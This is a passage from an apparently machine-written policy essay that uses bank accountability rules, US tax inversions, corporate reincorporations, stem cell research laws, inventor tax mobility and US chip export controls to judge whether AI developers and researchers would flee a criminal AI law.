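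HSBC compared possible locations by the size of its existing business there, the strength of regulation, economic importance, growth prospects and the financial effect of moving, and narrowed the choice to Britain and Hong Kong. HSBC could move to Hong Kong more easily than most companies could move abroad, because it had been based there until the early 1990s and its shares already had primary listings in both London and Hong Kong. According to GTR's *HSBC rejects Hong Kong move to keep London HQ*, Hong Kong produced 46% of HSBC's pre-tax profit and had a lower tax rate, and one report had estimated that moving could save $14 billion.

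In February 2016 HSBC's board voted unanimously to stay in London. HSBC (2016) cited London's standing as a financial centre, its pool of skilled people, and Britain's respected regulation and legal system, and said it could pursue growth in Asia from London. It also ended its three-yearly reviews of the location. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA (2016), responded that moving the domicile of such a bank was "a very major and complicated undertaking". HSBC had assets of about $2.5 trillion, roughly eight times Hong Kong's annual output, and a government that takes in a bank of that size may one day have to rescue it.

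Britain had changed its policies in the meantime. In July 2015 the government announced that it would cut the rate of the bank levy by more than half over six years and, from 2021, stop charging it on banks' foreign operations. It also introduced an 8% surcharge on bank profits, partly offsetting the cut. Three months later the Treasury dropped the reverse burden of proof. Sheffield (2016), in *Why is HSBC really keeping its global headquarters in the UK?*, noted that policy had loosened somewhat before the board's decision. HSBC may therefore have gained something by threatening to leave, though nobody outside the boardroom can say whether it would have left without these concessions.

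Personal liability seems to have had little to do with HSBC's decision. The bank's announcement does not mention it, although the board voted only three weeks before the regime and section 36 were due to take effect. Moving the head office would also have done little to protect most of the managers from liability. HSBC's British banking business would have stayed under the regime, which also covers the British branches of foreign banks and can apply to executives elsewhere in a group who help run its British firm. Only executives with no part in the British business could have escaped the regime by moving to Hong Kong.

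The clearest reported reaction to the planned liability rules came from Alan Thomson, a director of HSBC's British subsidiary, who was said to have resigned over them in October 2014. Resigning removed the risk, so he did not need to emigrate to avoid it.

### Recruitment and departures since 2016

Nobody appears to have published a causal study of whether the regime made bankers or banks leave Britain, or deterred others from coming. A researcher could compare departures from banks, which came under the regime in 2016, with departures from insurers and fund managers, which joined later. But the referendum on leaving the European Union took place three months after the regime began and affected the three industries differently, so its effects would be hard to separate from the regime's.

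The best evidence is the PRA's evaluation, which drew on a survey of 140 firms, interviews and regulatory records. Most firms said the regime had not made it harder to recruit people with the skills they needed. Some had trouble hiring from outside finance, particularly in information technology, partly because those skills were in demand everywhere. The PRA received 1,360 applications for approval in the year to September 2020, when there were about 7,850 approved roles, so plenty of people still wanted these jobs. About 95% of respondents thought the regime had improved behaviour.

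The PRA acknowledged that firms may answer too favourably when their own regulator runs the survey. The survey also missed anyone who had left the industry or never applied. The PRA had no quantitative data on whether the regime discouraged candidates from outside British finance, so it found no evidence either way. Some firms had told its supervisors that they occasionally lost a foreign candidate because of the rules, and others said this had never happened.

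Later evidence is less favourable to the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a consultation, in which several firms said that individual accountability deters international candidates, particularly Americans. They also complained of slow approvals, delays in obtaining criminal records checks and references from abroad, and rules that postpone bonuses. These firms wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to stress the harm, but their complaint is specific and believable. Counts of departures would miss this effect because they don't include bankers who turn down jobs in London. A strict AI law could likewise deter researchers from moving to a country, even if everyone already there stayed.

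### Similar rules abroad and the contrast with Brexit

Other financial centres soon adopted similar rules, leaving bankers who disliked personal accountability with fewer places to go. Hong Kong adopted its Manager-in-Charge regime in 2017, about a year after HSBC had considered moving there. It requires securities firms to name the person responsible for each of eight core functions, and relies mostly on the regulator's existing powers to punish those people. Australia's Bank Executive Accountability Regime, which began with the largest banks in 2018, required banks to defer part of executives' pay and let the regulator disqualify individuals. Ireland's version, which began in 2024, is closest to the British one and includes a similar duty of responsibility. Singapore has issued similar guidelines. The United States has no equivalent, which may help explain why firms mention American candidates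 in particular.

These countries did this without needing a treaty. Regulators in several financial centres had drawn similar lessons from the same crisis, and they could watch Britain try the idea first. International bodies also encouraged them, including the Financial Stability Board, which in 2018 recommended clear individual responsibilities. As more centres adopted such rules, the difference between p(home) and p(away) shrank for bankers considering a move between them.

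Brexit did lead banks to move business out of London. While Britain belonged to the EU's single market, a bank authorised in London could serve customers across the EU. When that right ended, many banks could no longer legally do much of this business from London, so they set up or enlarged subsidiaries in the EU. New Financial, a London think tank, counted more than 440 financial firms that had moved some business, staff or assets by April 2021. It found that banks had moved or were moving over £900 billion in assets, about a tenth of the British banking system, and that firms had moved about 7,400 jobs. The accountancy firm EY, which tracked announcements by large financial firms, put the totals in March 2022 at about £1.3 trillion in assets and 7,000 jobs.

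The banks moved assets far more readily than people. The jobs they moved made up less than 1% of the more than one million in British finance. They moved what they needed to keep their European customers and left most of their staff, and usually their headquarters, in place. Dublin was the most popular destination in New Financial's count, although Ireland was already planning its own accountability regime. Access to customers evidently mattered more to these firms than the prospect of personal liability for their managers. An AI developer would not gain such access by moving, because a ban on deployment in its home country would still apply to it.

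### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Ten years after the regime began, ministers decided it had become a burden on growth. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) opened a consultation in July 2025, and the Treasury and both regulators set a target to halve the regime's regulatory burden. The case for reform was mainly about paperwork. Large firms had to repeat thousands of individual assessments every year, and many respondents thought the resulting certificates had become a formality. Firms had to update statements of responsibilities for trivial changes and report minor disciplinary matters. Respondents also argued that delays and unfamiliar rules made London less attractive to executives who could work anywhere.

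The regulators changed their own rules first. Most of the changes took effect on 24 April 2026 and eased requirements on criminal record checks, temporary cover for absent managers, references and responsibility statements (FCA, *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review*, 2026). The government also proposed cutting the legal deadline for approving a senior manager from three months to two. This will make little difference, since the PRA was already deciding 98% of applications within two months (FCA, 2026).

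A second set of proposals followed in October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the regulators want to end formal certification for about 139,000 staff, and that the FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year. Far fewer roles would also require enhanced checks by regulators, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). For some senior posts, a firm would only have to notify the regulator of its choice. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people might slip through. Parts of the package need new legislation, and the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) was still before the House of Commons in late November.

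The Treasury's list of legislative changes includes neither the duty of responsibility nor section 36. Managers a firm appoints by notification will have the same obligations as those a regulator approves. Ministers who wanted London to compete for business therefore chose to cut administration and keep personal liability, much as the committee that warned of New York's decline had advised in the United States. Some firms will still find this insufficient, since respondents told the Treasury that individual accountability itself would still make Britain look less competitive after the reforms.

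### What an unused offence can show

Bankers have hardly been exposed to criminal liability, so this evidence does not show that they would stay if they were. Moving abroad helps someone avoid criminal liability only if it lowers their chance of conviction, and it could not do that for a senior banker in Britain who expected no prosecutions at all. Staying was sensible even for a banker who was terrified of prison and could have moved easily.

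The early reactions are more informative, because in 2014 nobody knew how prosecutors would use the offence. Bankers then faced a new crime with a seven-year sentence and a separate proposed rule, dropped in October 2015, that would have made them justify their conduct to regulators. The reported response was one resignation and many complaints, with no known exodus. However, bankers could already see that the offence would be hard to prove and would apply only if a bank collapsed.

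The absence of an exodus from London may be a sign that section 36 is weak, since an offence that does not deter bankers gives them no reason to leave. When the offence was new, Black and Kershaw warned in *Criminalising Bank managers* that prosecutions might never happen, or might fail. They still shared the parliamentary commission's hope that the offence would make senior managers "pause for thought".

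A criminal law on AI could be similarly weak if it punished executives only after their system had caused a catastrophe. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead make building or possessing a forbidden system a crime in itself, so prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster or prove what had caused it. A large training run also leaves plenty of evidence. The chance of conviction at home could therefore be much higher than any British banker has faced, which could give executives a stronger reason to leave if they could get beyond the prosecutors' reach.

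## Tax inversions: moving a company's legal home without its operations

Many American companies with large foreign profits moved their legal home abroad through tax inversions, transactions that place a company under a new foreign parent, usually to lower its tax. McDermott, an engineering company, carried out the first in 1983, when it moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) lists 60 completed inversions from 1983 to 2015.

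### How an inversion works

Until 2018 the United States taxed a multinational with an American parent on its profits worldwide, at 35%, although the company could put off the tax on most foreign profits until it brought them home. A multinational with a foreign parent generally owed US tax only on what it earned in the United States. The difference depended on where the parent was incorporated, and it did not matter where the managers worked. An inversion changes the parent in four steps:

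1. The American company finds a foreign company to merge with. Before 2004 it could simply set up a foreign subsidiary of its own.
2. A foreign company, either the merger partner or a new holding company, becomes the parent of the whole group. The American company's shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the foreign parent.
3. The American company survives as a subsidiary. It keeps its staff, buildings and contracts, and still owes US tax on its American profits.
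4. The group moves its foreign businesses out from under the American subsidiary, so that their future profits never pass through an American company.

The group can then reduce its tax on American profits too. A foreign affiliate lends money to the American subsidiary, which deducts the interest from its taxable profit, a practice known as earnings stripping. If this shifts $50 million of profit from a country with a 35% tax rate to one with a 15% rate, the group saves $10 million.

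Congress restricted inversions in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. The Internal Revenue Code's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, usually known as section 7874, divide these deals according to how much of the foreign parent the American company's former shareholders own:

- At 80% or more, US tax law treats the new parent as an American company, so the inversion achieves nothing.
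- From 60% to just under 80%, the parent counts as foreign, but for ten years the American company cannot use losses to shelter the gains it makes by transferring assets to the foreign group.
- Below 60%, the section does not apply.

An exception covers groups with "substantial business activities" in the new parent's country. Since 2012 the Treasury has required about a quarter of the group's employees, payroll, tangible assets and income to be there, and few American multinationals could meet that test in Ireland or Bermuda.

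### Medtronic and Pfizer

Medtronic, a Minneapolis company that makes pacemakers and other medical devices, announced in June 2014 that it would buy Covidien for about $42.9 billion (Medtronic, 2014). Covidien was legally Irish, but its operational headquarters were in Mansfield, Massachusetts, according to ODT's *Medtronic Finally Closes Covidien Purchase* (2015). A new Irish company, Medtronic plc, became the parent of both. Covidien's shareholders received cash and about 30% of the new parent. Medtronic's shareholders exchanged their shares one for one and held about 70%, which was inside the middle band of section 7874.

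The deal closed in January 2015. The principal executive offices were now in Ireland, but the same chief executive ran the group and its operational headquarters stayed in Minneapolis, where Medtronic employed more than 8,000 people. Medtronic announced no transfer of laboratories abroad and promised to invest an extra $10 billion in American technology, including research, over ten years. The customers also stayed where they were. When the deal was announced, the two companies made a little over half of their combined $27 billion in sales in the United States.

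More than a decade later, little has changed. Medtronic's *Form 10-K* (2025) lists executive offices in Galway and shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange. In 2026 Medtronic's website still listed Minneapolis as its operational headquarters. Because the Irish parent reports to the SEC, its chief executive and chief financial officer must still sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications.

A much larger inversion failed. In November 2015 the drug companies Pfizer and Allergan agreed to a merger worth about $160 billion (Pfizer and Allergan, 2015). Allergan already had an Irish parent, although finanzen.at (2016) described it as run from New Jersey. A subsidiary of that parent would merge into Pfizer, and the parent would be renamed Pfizer plc. Pfizer's chief executive would lead the group, and all eleven Pfizer directors would sit on the fifteen-member board.

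| | Medtronic before | Medtronic after | Pfizer before | Pfizer plc as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's legal home | United States | Ireland | United States | Ireland |
| Principal executive offices | Minneapolis | Ireland | New York | Ireland |
| Operational headquarters | Minneapolis | Minneapolis | New York | New York |
| Share listing | New York | New York | New York | New York |

Pfizer's shareholders would have owned about 56% of the combined company, just low enough to avoid section 7874 altogether. On 4 April 2016, the Treasury changed how it calculated this percentage. The U.S. Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2016) explains that some foreign companies had bought one American company after another, issuing new shares each time, until they were big enough to absorb a still larger one. Under the new rule, the Treasury would ignore shares that the foreign company had issued to buy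 American companies in the previous three years. Allergan had grown in this way, and the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, pointed out that Allergan had itself inverted to Ireland only a couple of years earlier.

Pfizer's shareholders would hold 56 of every 100 shares in the combined company, and Allergan's would hold 44. If the Treasury ignored seven of Allergan's 44, the Pfizer shareholders' stake would rise to 56 out of 93, or just over 60%. If it ignored 30, their stake would reach 80%, and the new Irish parent would count as American. Two days after the Treasury's announcement, Pfizer called off the merger, attributed the decision to the Treasury's action, and agreed to pay Allergan $150 million for its expenses (Pfizer, 2016). Pfizer remained an American company, but it would have been run from New York even under an Irish parent.

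### How much companies saved

The Congressional Budget Office compared companies' tax before and after inversions completed from 1994 to 2014. The average company's worldwide tax fell from 29% of its earnings in the year before inverting to 18% in the year after, a saving of about $45 million a year in 2014 dollars. US tax fell by more, about $65 million, because companies moved some profit abroad and paid tax on it there. One company saved $237 million, but seven of the 26 in the sample seem to have ended up with a higher tax bill.

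These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical inversion. They leave out half of the 52 inversions in the period, mostly because the companies had made losses, and the omitted companies tended to be smaller. Tax rates also fell at companies that did not invert, by about a third as much, according to a 2004 study by Jim Seida and William Wempe that the Budget Office cites. The study also found that much of the benefit of the 2002 inversions seemed to come from shifting profit through debt.

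Investors expected to gain from inversions. Share prices rose by an average of 1.7% when companies announced an inversion, according to a 2002 study by the economists Mihir Desai and James Hines, which the Budget Office used to compile its list. Large companies with extensive foreign assets and heavy debts were the most likely to invert, as one would expect if tax was the motive.

Inverting could also make shareholders pay capital gains tax on their old shares, and some Medtronic shareholders sued over this. The company had to pay lawyers and bankers, and it risked losing customers and government contracts. Congress had barred the Department of Homeland Security from doing business with inverted companies. Since 2005, officers and directors of companies in the middle band have also owed a special tax on their share-based pay. The rate was 15% until December 2017, when Congress raised it to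 20% for later inversions. Medtronic agreed to pay this tax for its executives, so its shareholders bore a penalty that Congress had aimed at the people making the decision, which could not happen with a prison sentence.

Even so, the savings recurred every year and hardly anyone had to relocate. Inversions are the best evidence for the flight claim because they show that large, respectable companies will move their legal home out of the United States when this saves enough money and disrupts little. Most companies still stayed. In pharmaceuticals, the industry with the most inversions, the nine companies that had completed one by 2015 held only about 3% of the industry's assets.

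### How companies responded to stricter rules

Many companies inverted from 1999 to 2002, often by creating a parent in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, which had no corporate income tax. Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, conclude that the 2004 law effectively ended moves to tax havens where companies did no real business. Inversions stopped briefly, then resumed through the two routes Congress had left open. Some companies used the exception for substantial business activities until the Treasury tightened it in 2012. Others merged with foreign companies, and seven inversions took place in 2012 alone.

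In the first nine months of 2014, ten companies with combined assets of about $300 billion announced that they were considering inversions. In September the Treasury made it harder to stay under the ownership thresholds and to reach existing foreign profits without paying US tax. Only four of the ten inversions went ahead. AbbVie, a drug company, cancelled its plan after the new rules, but the rules did not cause every cancellation. Pfizer's proposed merger with AstraZeneca, which accounted for more than half of the group's assets, had collapsed earlier because the two sides could not agree. Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, had already given up its plan in August, and its chief executive cited public and political pressure.

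Smaller inversions continued. Companies proposed at least 14 more between the September notice and January 2017, and completed 11 of them by the end of 2016. The rules therefore stopped some very large deals but did not end inversions. The decline was steeper after the April 2016 action. Marples and Gravelle report that Irish acquisitions of American businesses fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. These figures include ordinary takeovers, but most of the fall came before Congress weakened the incentive to invert by cutting the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in December 2017.

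Restricting inversions may also cause a few companies to move real operations abroad. Foreign buyers later acquired three of the six companies that abandoned inversions in 2014. These sales produced similar tax savings, but the Budget Office considers a takeover more likely than an inversion to move business activity out of the country, because Americans lose control of the company.

Governments could also stop using place of incorporation to decide a company's nationality. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed treating a merged company as American for tax purposes if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it, or if people in the United States managed and controlled it. A rule based on management would have applied to Medtronic plc, which would have had to move its managers to avoid it.

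### A California AI developer with an Irish parent

If a California developer worth $800 billion wanted to invert to save tax, it would need to merge with a foreign company worth more than $200 billion so that its own shareholders held less than 80% of the combined company. Few foreign companies are worth that much.

But a developer that wanted to escape criminal law could ignore the ownership test, because section 7874 treats a company above the threshold as domestic only "for purposes of this title", meaning the tax code. The developer could put itself under an empty Irish or Singaporean holding company, go on paying tax as an American company, and have a foreign parent for every other purpose. This would be far cheaper than moving its researchers or data centres.

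Moving a developer's legal home abroad would do very little to shield it from criminal liability. Tax residence depends on where the parent is incorporated because Congress chose that test, whereas criminal jurisdiction depends mainly on where people commit the offence, though countries can also prosecute some conduct that occurs abroad. If Congress made it a crime to develop certain AI systems, the developer's staff in California would be committing that crime whether the parent was incorporated in Delaware or Ireland.

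The American subsidiary would be the easiest target. Federal prosecutors could charge it under a federal AI law, and California's attorney general or a county district attorney could charge it under state law. American courts generally hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, and foreign ownership is no defence. The subsidiary would also own most of what a court could seize, including the offices, bank accounts and any data centres in the United States.

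In December 2018, *Medical Device Maker ev3 Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $17.9 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, announced criminal charges against ev3, a Minnesota subsidiary of Medtronic. ev3 had promoted a device for use outside the brain, although regulators had approved it only for use inside. The company agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour, and a federal judge in Boston accepted the deal, as MassDevice's *Judge accepts Medtronic plea deal in ev3 off-label marketing case* reports. Having an Irish parent did not protect ev3. Medtronic had played no part in the offence, which ended before it or Covidien owned the company, but it agreed to change how it paid the sales force and to monitor compliance. Prosecutors did not try to charge the parent or an executive, so the case is evidence only about subsidiaries.

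To convict the Irish parent, prosecutors would also have to prove that people acting for it took part in the crime, for example by ordering the training run or conspiring to conceal it, because owning a company that commits a crime is not normally a crime in itself. In a group like Medtronic's this might not be difficult, because the people who run the parent work in the United States. If the chief executive approved a forbidden project from an office in San Francisco, the parent would have acted in California too. Since 2016, federal rules have let prosecutors serve a summons on a foreign company that has no American address. If the parent ignored it, a court could still act against its American assets. The most valuable of these would probably be its shares in the California subsidiary.

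An inversion would not protect executives who stayed in California, because prosecutors would charge them for their own conduct and they could be arrested at home. An Irish director who attended board meetings in Dublin would be harder to reach, but probably had little to do with building the system. A chief executive who moved to Dublin would also be harder to reach, but that protection would come from living there, not from the holding company.

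The new parent would also be subject to another country's criminal law. Irish prosecutors could charge an Irish parent with offences under Irish law, and Singapore's could do the same with a Singaporean parent. If the parent's new country later passed its own criminal law on AI, the group could face prosecution both there and in the country it had left.

Moving only the legal home is cheap, but the two chances of punishment in the condition for when leaving pays, p(home) and p(away), are almost equal. If both are 2%, even a $1 million restructuring is a waste of money.

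A foreign parent could be more useful as the first stage of a slower departure. The group could transfer its patents and trained models to the parent, hire new researchers in Dublin and let the California office shrink. Medtronic's staying in Minneapolis is only weak evidence against this, because moving its staff would not have affected whether it counted as an Irish company. An AI developer facing a ban would have a reason to move its staff, but it would then bear the costs that an inversion is designed to avoid. Anyone who worked on the banned system in California during the transition could still face prosecution.

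### Moving from Delaware to Texas or Nevada

American companies can change their legal home without leaving the country. Most large ones are Delaware corporations, whatever state they operate in, and the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations between its directors and shareholders. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, then worth about $56 billion. Musk's rocket company SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas the next month, and Tesla's shareholders voted in June to move Tesla's there too. Dropbox reincorporated in Nevada in 2025, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that November that it would reincorporate in Texas.

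These companies wanted different corporate law. A 2025 Texas statute lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion. Nevada generally makes directors and officers personally liable to the company only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. Delaware responded in March 2025 by making it easier for directors and controlling shareholders to defend their deals in court, much as Britain relaxed its bank levy while HSBC was considering a move to Hong Kong.

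Changing a company's legal home could matter to the directors of an AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware allows shareholders to sue directors who fail to make a good-faith effort to oversee whether the company obeys the law. If a developer were convicted of an AI offence, its directors might face such a suit, which they would have a better chance of defeating in Nevada or Texas.

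Reincorporating in another state would not affect the prosecution. Federal criminal law applies in all fifty states, and a state can punish crimes that companies from other states commit on its territory. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, while it was still a Delaware company, and kept its car factory in Fremont, California. A manager there who broke California's criminal law could face the same charge whether Tesla was incorporated in Delaware or Texas.

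## How individual researchers respond to legal and tax differences between countries

Researchers don't necessarily move when their company changes its legal home, and they can emigrate without it. To do so, they need a job offer and usually a visa, but not their board's approval. The closest precedent for threatening researchers with prison is in research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists first isolated in 1998. These cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body, and obtaining them normally destroys an embryo a few days old. Some governments funded this research while others made it a crime, so scientists who cared enough about it could move to a country that supported it.

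### Germany's stem cell laws

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991, forbids using an embryo for any purpose except pregnancy. German scientists therefore could not produce embryonic stem cells, but the Act did not mention importing them. In 2000 Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell researcher, applied for a public grant for a project that needed imported cells, and after a long debate parliament passed the Stem Cell Act in 2002.

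Taupitz's *The German Stem Cell Act* describes a ban on importing and using embryonic stem cells, with exceptions. To qualify, the cells had to come from lines that existed abroad before 1 January 2002, so that German demand would not cause anyone to destroy more embryos. The research had to serve an important aim that no other method could achieve, and a federal agency had to approve each project. Anyone who imported or used the cells without approval faced up to three years in prison. The permitted lines were of poor quality by later standards, and Taupitz thinks the cut-off date had become almost a complete ban by 2008.

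Working with scientists abroad was also legally risky. Under general German criminal law, a scientist in Germany who helps to produce embryonic stem cells abroad commits an offence even if the other country allows it. Lawyers disagreed about whether this also applied to using newer cell lines. On the stricter view, a scientist in Bonn could be guilty if a Swedish laboratory working on the same project had legally used a newer line in Sweden. Stafford reported in *Germany drafts stem cell plan* that a study for the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, had warned scientists that even emailing or phoning informal advice to colleagues producing the cells abroad could lead to prosecution.

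Professors faced a further risk because some German criminal law applies to public officials abroad, and university staff can count as officials. A legal opinion for the Research Foundation, described in The Scientist, suggested that German researchers might find conditions easier abroad but should be careful if they held a professorship. A professor visiting a foreign laboratory might therefore have been at greater legal risk than one who had resigned and emigrated.

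It is hard to say how many scientists left. A little over a year after the Act took effect, the authorities had approved only five imports, and Stafford, in *Stem cells trickle into Germany*, noted that some people took this as a sign that leading scientists were taking their work abroad. But there would also be few applications if scientists had stayed in Germany and changed subject. The Research Foundation said in 2006 that it knew of scientists who had avoided or withdrawn from the field because they saw no prospects there and because the work had a bad reputation in Germany. Brüstle, by then at the University of Bonn, told Russo (2005), in *Follow the Money*, that he thought about leaving every day, but he stayed.

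Researchers can avoid criminal liability without emigrating by changing fields, much as executives can by resigning. An engineer who trains frontier models could work on medical imaging or weather forecasting instead.

In April 2008 the German parliament voted 346 to 228 to relax the Act. It moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the Act, including its criminal offence, to cells located in Germany. The Research Foundation had wanted to abolish the offence and the National Ethics Council to reduce it to a regulatory breach, but parliament kept the prison sentence. It also left the Embryo Protection Act unchanged, so helping to produce new cells abroad was still legally risky.

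Taupitz attributes the pressure for reform more to isolation than to emigration. German scientists could hardly join international projects because their foreign partners, too, were worried about German law. An AI law could have the same effect if it left unclear whether someone in the country may review a foreign colleague's code.

### American scientists and the limits on federal funding

President George W. Bush chose a milder policy, under which the federal government would pay only for research on stem cell lines that already existed in August 2001. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money. Some states were stricter. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, cites a 1989 Pennsylvania law that makes some experiments on an "unborn child" a felony and may cover the production of new lines. California voters, by contrast,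 approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004.

The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. He decided to leave before Bush announced the policy, and cited political uncertainty as a main reason. To find out whether Pedersen was typical, Levine surveyed stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes in the autumn of 2005, inviting 1,033 and receiving 365 usable replies. A few months later he put similar questions to biomedical researchers in less controversial fields and received 1,029 usable replies.

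Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% in the other fields. Levine then used a regression to separate the effect of state law from the effects of age, tenure, country of birth and anything that made a state unattractive to all biomedical researchers. Working in a restrictive state raised a stem cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, but working in a permissive state did not clearly lower it.

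These were intentions, mostly to move within the United States. Levine also asked about job offers, and the California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the results. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts in other fields to have received an offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% had offers from both abroad and within the country. California accounted for 34% of the offers to stem cell scientists of all ranks and 11% of those to other researchers.

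BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* pointed out that the survey behind the figure of 5.3 had found too few foreign offers for firm conclusions, and that getting an offer doesn't mean a scientist will move. A young, fashionable field attracts offers anyway. Levine himself told Capitol Weekly in *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that most scientists would rather stay in the country if they had the choice.

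The addresses that scientists gave on their publications from 1998 to 2008 support him. Moves abroad by researchers who worked with human embryos rose in 2003, by an amount that could be due to chance, and soon fell back. After the California vote, the share of those changing cities who went to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then also returned to normal. California's permissive policy seems to have drawn some scientists who might otherwise have left the country. A federal criminal law on AI would apply in every state, so researchers could not avoid it by moving within the country.

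Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimate that US output in human embryonic stem cell research fell 35–40% below its expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It recovered largely through elite universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* finds no overall loss of output over the decade, but it agrees that research to create new cell lines declined, and suggests that state money and foreign collaboration partly offset the federal limits. The federal policy restricted only funding, so Americans could stay at home and share a project with a laboratory in a more permissive country, an arrangement for which German researchers risked prison.

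Scientists also differ in which foreign countries they would consider. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that permissive policy helps predict which countries they prefer, but that China appeals mostly to US-based scientists of Chinese origin.

### What taxes reveal about top inventors

Tax research offers better data on actual moves, since tax rates change often and patents record where inventors live. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) uses patents to track inventors across eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. It focuses mainly on "superstars", the top 1% by the number and influence of their patents. The average superstar's patents had received 1,019 citations, compared with 11 for the median inventor's.

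A government that cuts its top tax rate may also make other changes that attract inventors. To allow for this, the researchers compared superstar inventors with good inventors who earned less. Both groups have the same government and economy, but the top rate falls mainly on the superstars, so a difference in how the groups move is probably due to tax.

The estimated elasticity, meaning the percentage change in the number of inventors when the share of income they keep rises by 1%, was about 0.03 for superstar inventors in their home country and about 1 for foreign ones. If a country cuts its top tax rate from 60% to 50%, an inventor keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 40, which is 25% more. The country would then keep about 1% more of its own superstars and have 26% more foreign ones. A country with 1,000 of its own and 100 from abroad would have roughly ten more domestic superstars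 and 26 more foreign ones.

The effect of a tax cut varies a good deal by country. If the tax rate fell by ten percentage points, Britain would keep 8.1% more of its own superstars and the United States only 0.1% more, though the United States would have 18.3% more foreign superstars.

Part of the gap between citizens and foreigners comes from simple arithmetic. In the model, a person's elasticity is

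α × (1 − P),

where P is the chance that the person lives in the country in question, and α is the strength of the response to after-tax income, about 1.24 in the version behind these figures. Someone with a 97.5% chance of living at home has an elasticity of 1.24 × 0.025, or 0.03. A foreigner with a 15% chance of living in that country has an elasticity of 1.24 × 0.85, or about 1.05. Both care equally about money, but family, language and habit hold nearly all citizens at home, so a small change in pay tips very few of them. A foreigner is more often close to indifferent between several countries. The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because a country has far fewer foreign inventors to begin with.

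The foreign elasticity covers people who decide not to come as well as people who leave. In 1986 the United States passed a law cutting its top tax rate from 50% to 28%. Annual growth in the number of foreign superstar inventors there then rose from 6.8% to 16.4%, while growth hardly changed among foreign inventors ranked slightly lower.

Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors who had worked for multinationals responded more to tax differences, perhaps because transferring within a company is easier than finding a new job. Inventors responded less to a country's tax if their company did much of its research there. Their summary for Microeconomic Insights, *How tax rates influence the migration of superstar inventors*, suggests that career concerns can outweigh tax and that such companies may discourage their top inventors from leaving the main laboratory.

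People move more readily within one country, where nobody needs a visa. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) counted moves between American states from 1977 to 2010 by "star scientists", the most prolific 5% of American patent holders. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the net flow of stars towards it eventually rose by 1.8%. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.03 because it describes only the few who move each year. The same 1% rise in relative income increases the number of stars living in the state by about 0.4% a year.

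By this estimate, New York gained about three star scientists a year by cutting its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006. Over ten years the gain would be 30, or 2.6% of the state's total. Moretti and Wilson also found that academic scientists did not respond to personal taxes, possibly because they care more about colleagues and prestige. Similarly, 37% of laboratory heads in Levine's survey chose the network of collaborators as the most important factor in a move, while only 15% chose state funding for stem cell research.

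### The American rule on chip engineers in China

On 7 October 2022, as part of its export controls on China, the US Commerce Department barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese factories without a licence. Unlike a tax or a funding limit, the rule directly prohibited people from doing the work. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so the rule covered an American engineer in Shanghai even if the job, employer and factory were all Chinese. Wilful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison.

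Companies reacted within days. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American engineers to stop development work, and the memory-chip maker YMTC reportedly asked Americans in core technical posts to leave. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many had been born in China, trained in the United States and then returned.

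Moving abroad could not protect these people, who already lived there. They could change jobs, seek a licence, or give up their American status. Gerald Yin, a former American citizen who founded the toolmaker AMEC, stayed at his company, whose annual report listed him as a Chinese national in 2025. His case may be unusual, since nobody seems to have published a full count of who resigned and who renounced. The quick withdrawals suggest that employers and engineers took the threat seriously before any court had tested it.

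The Commerce Department narrowed the rule a year later because it had applied to people whose employers the US government trusted. The change exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or close allies.

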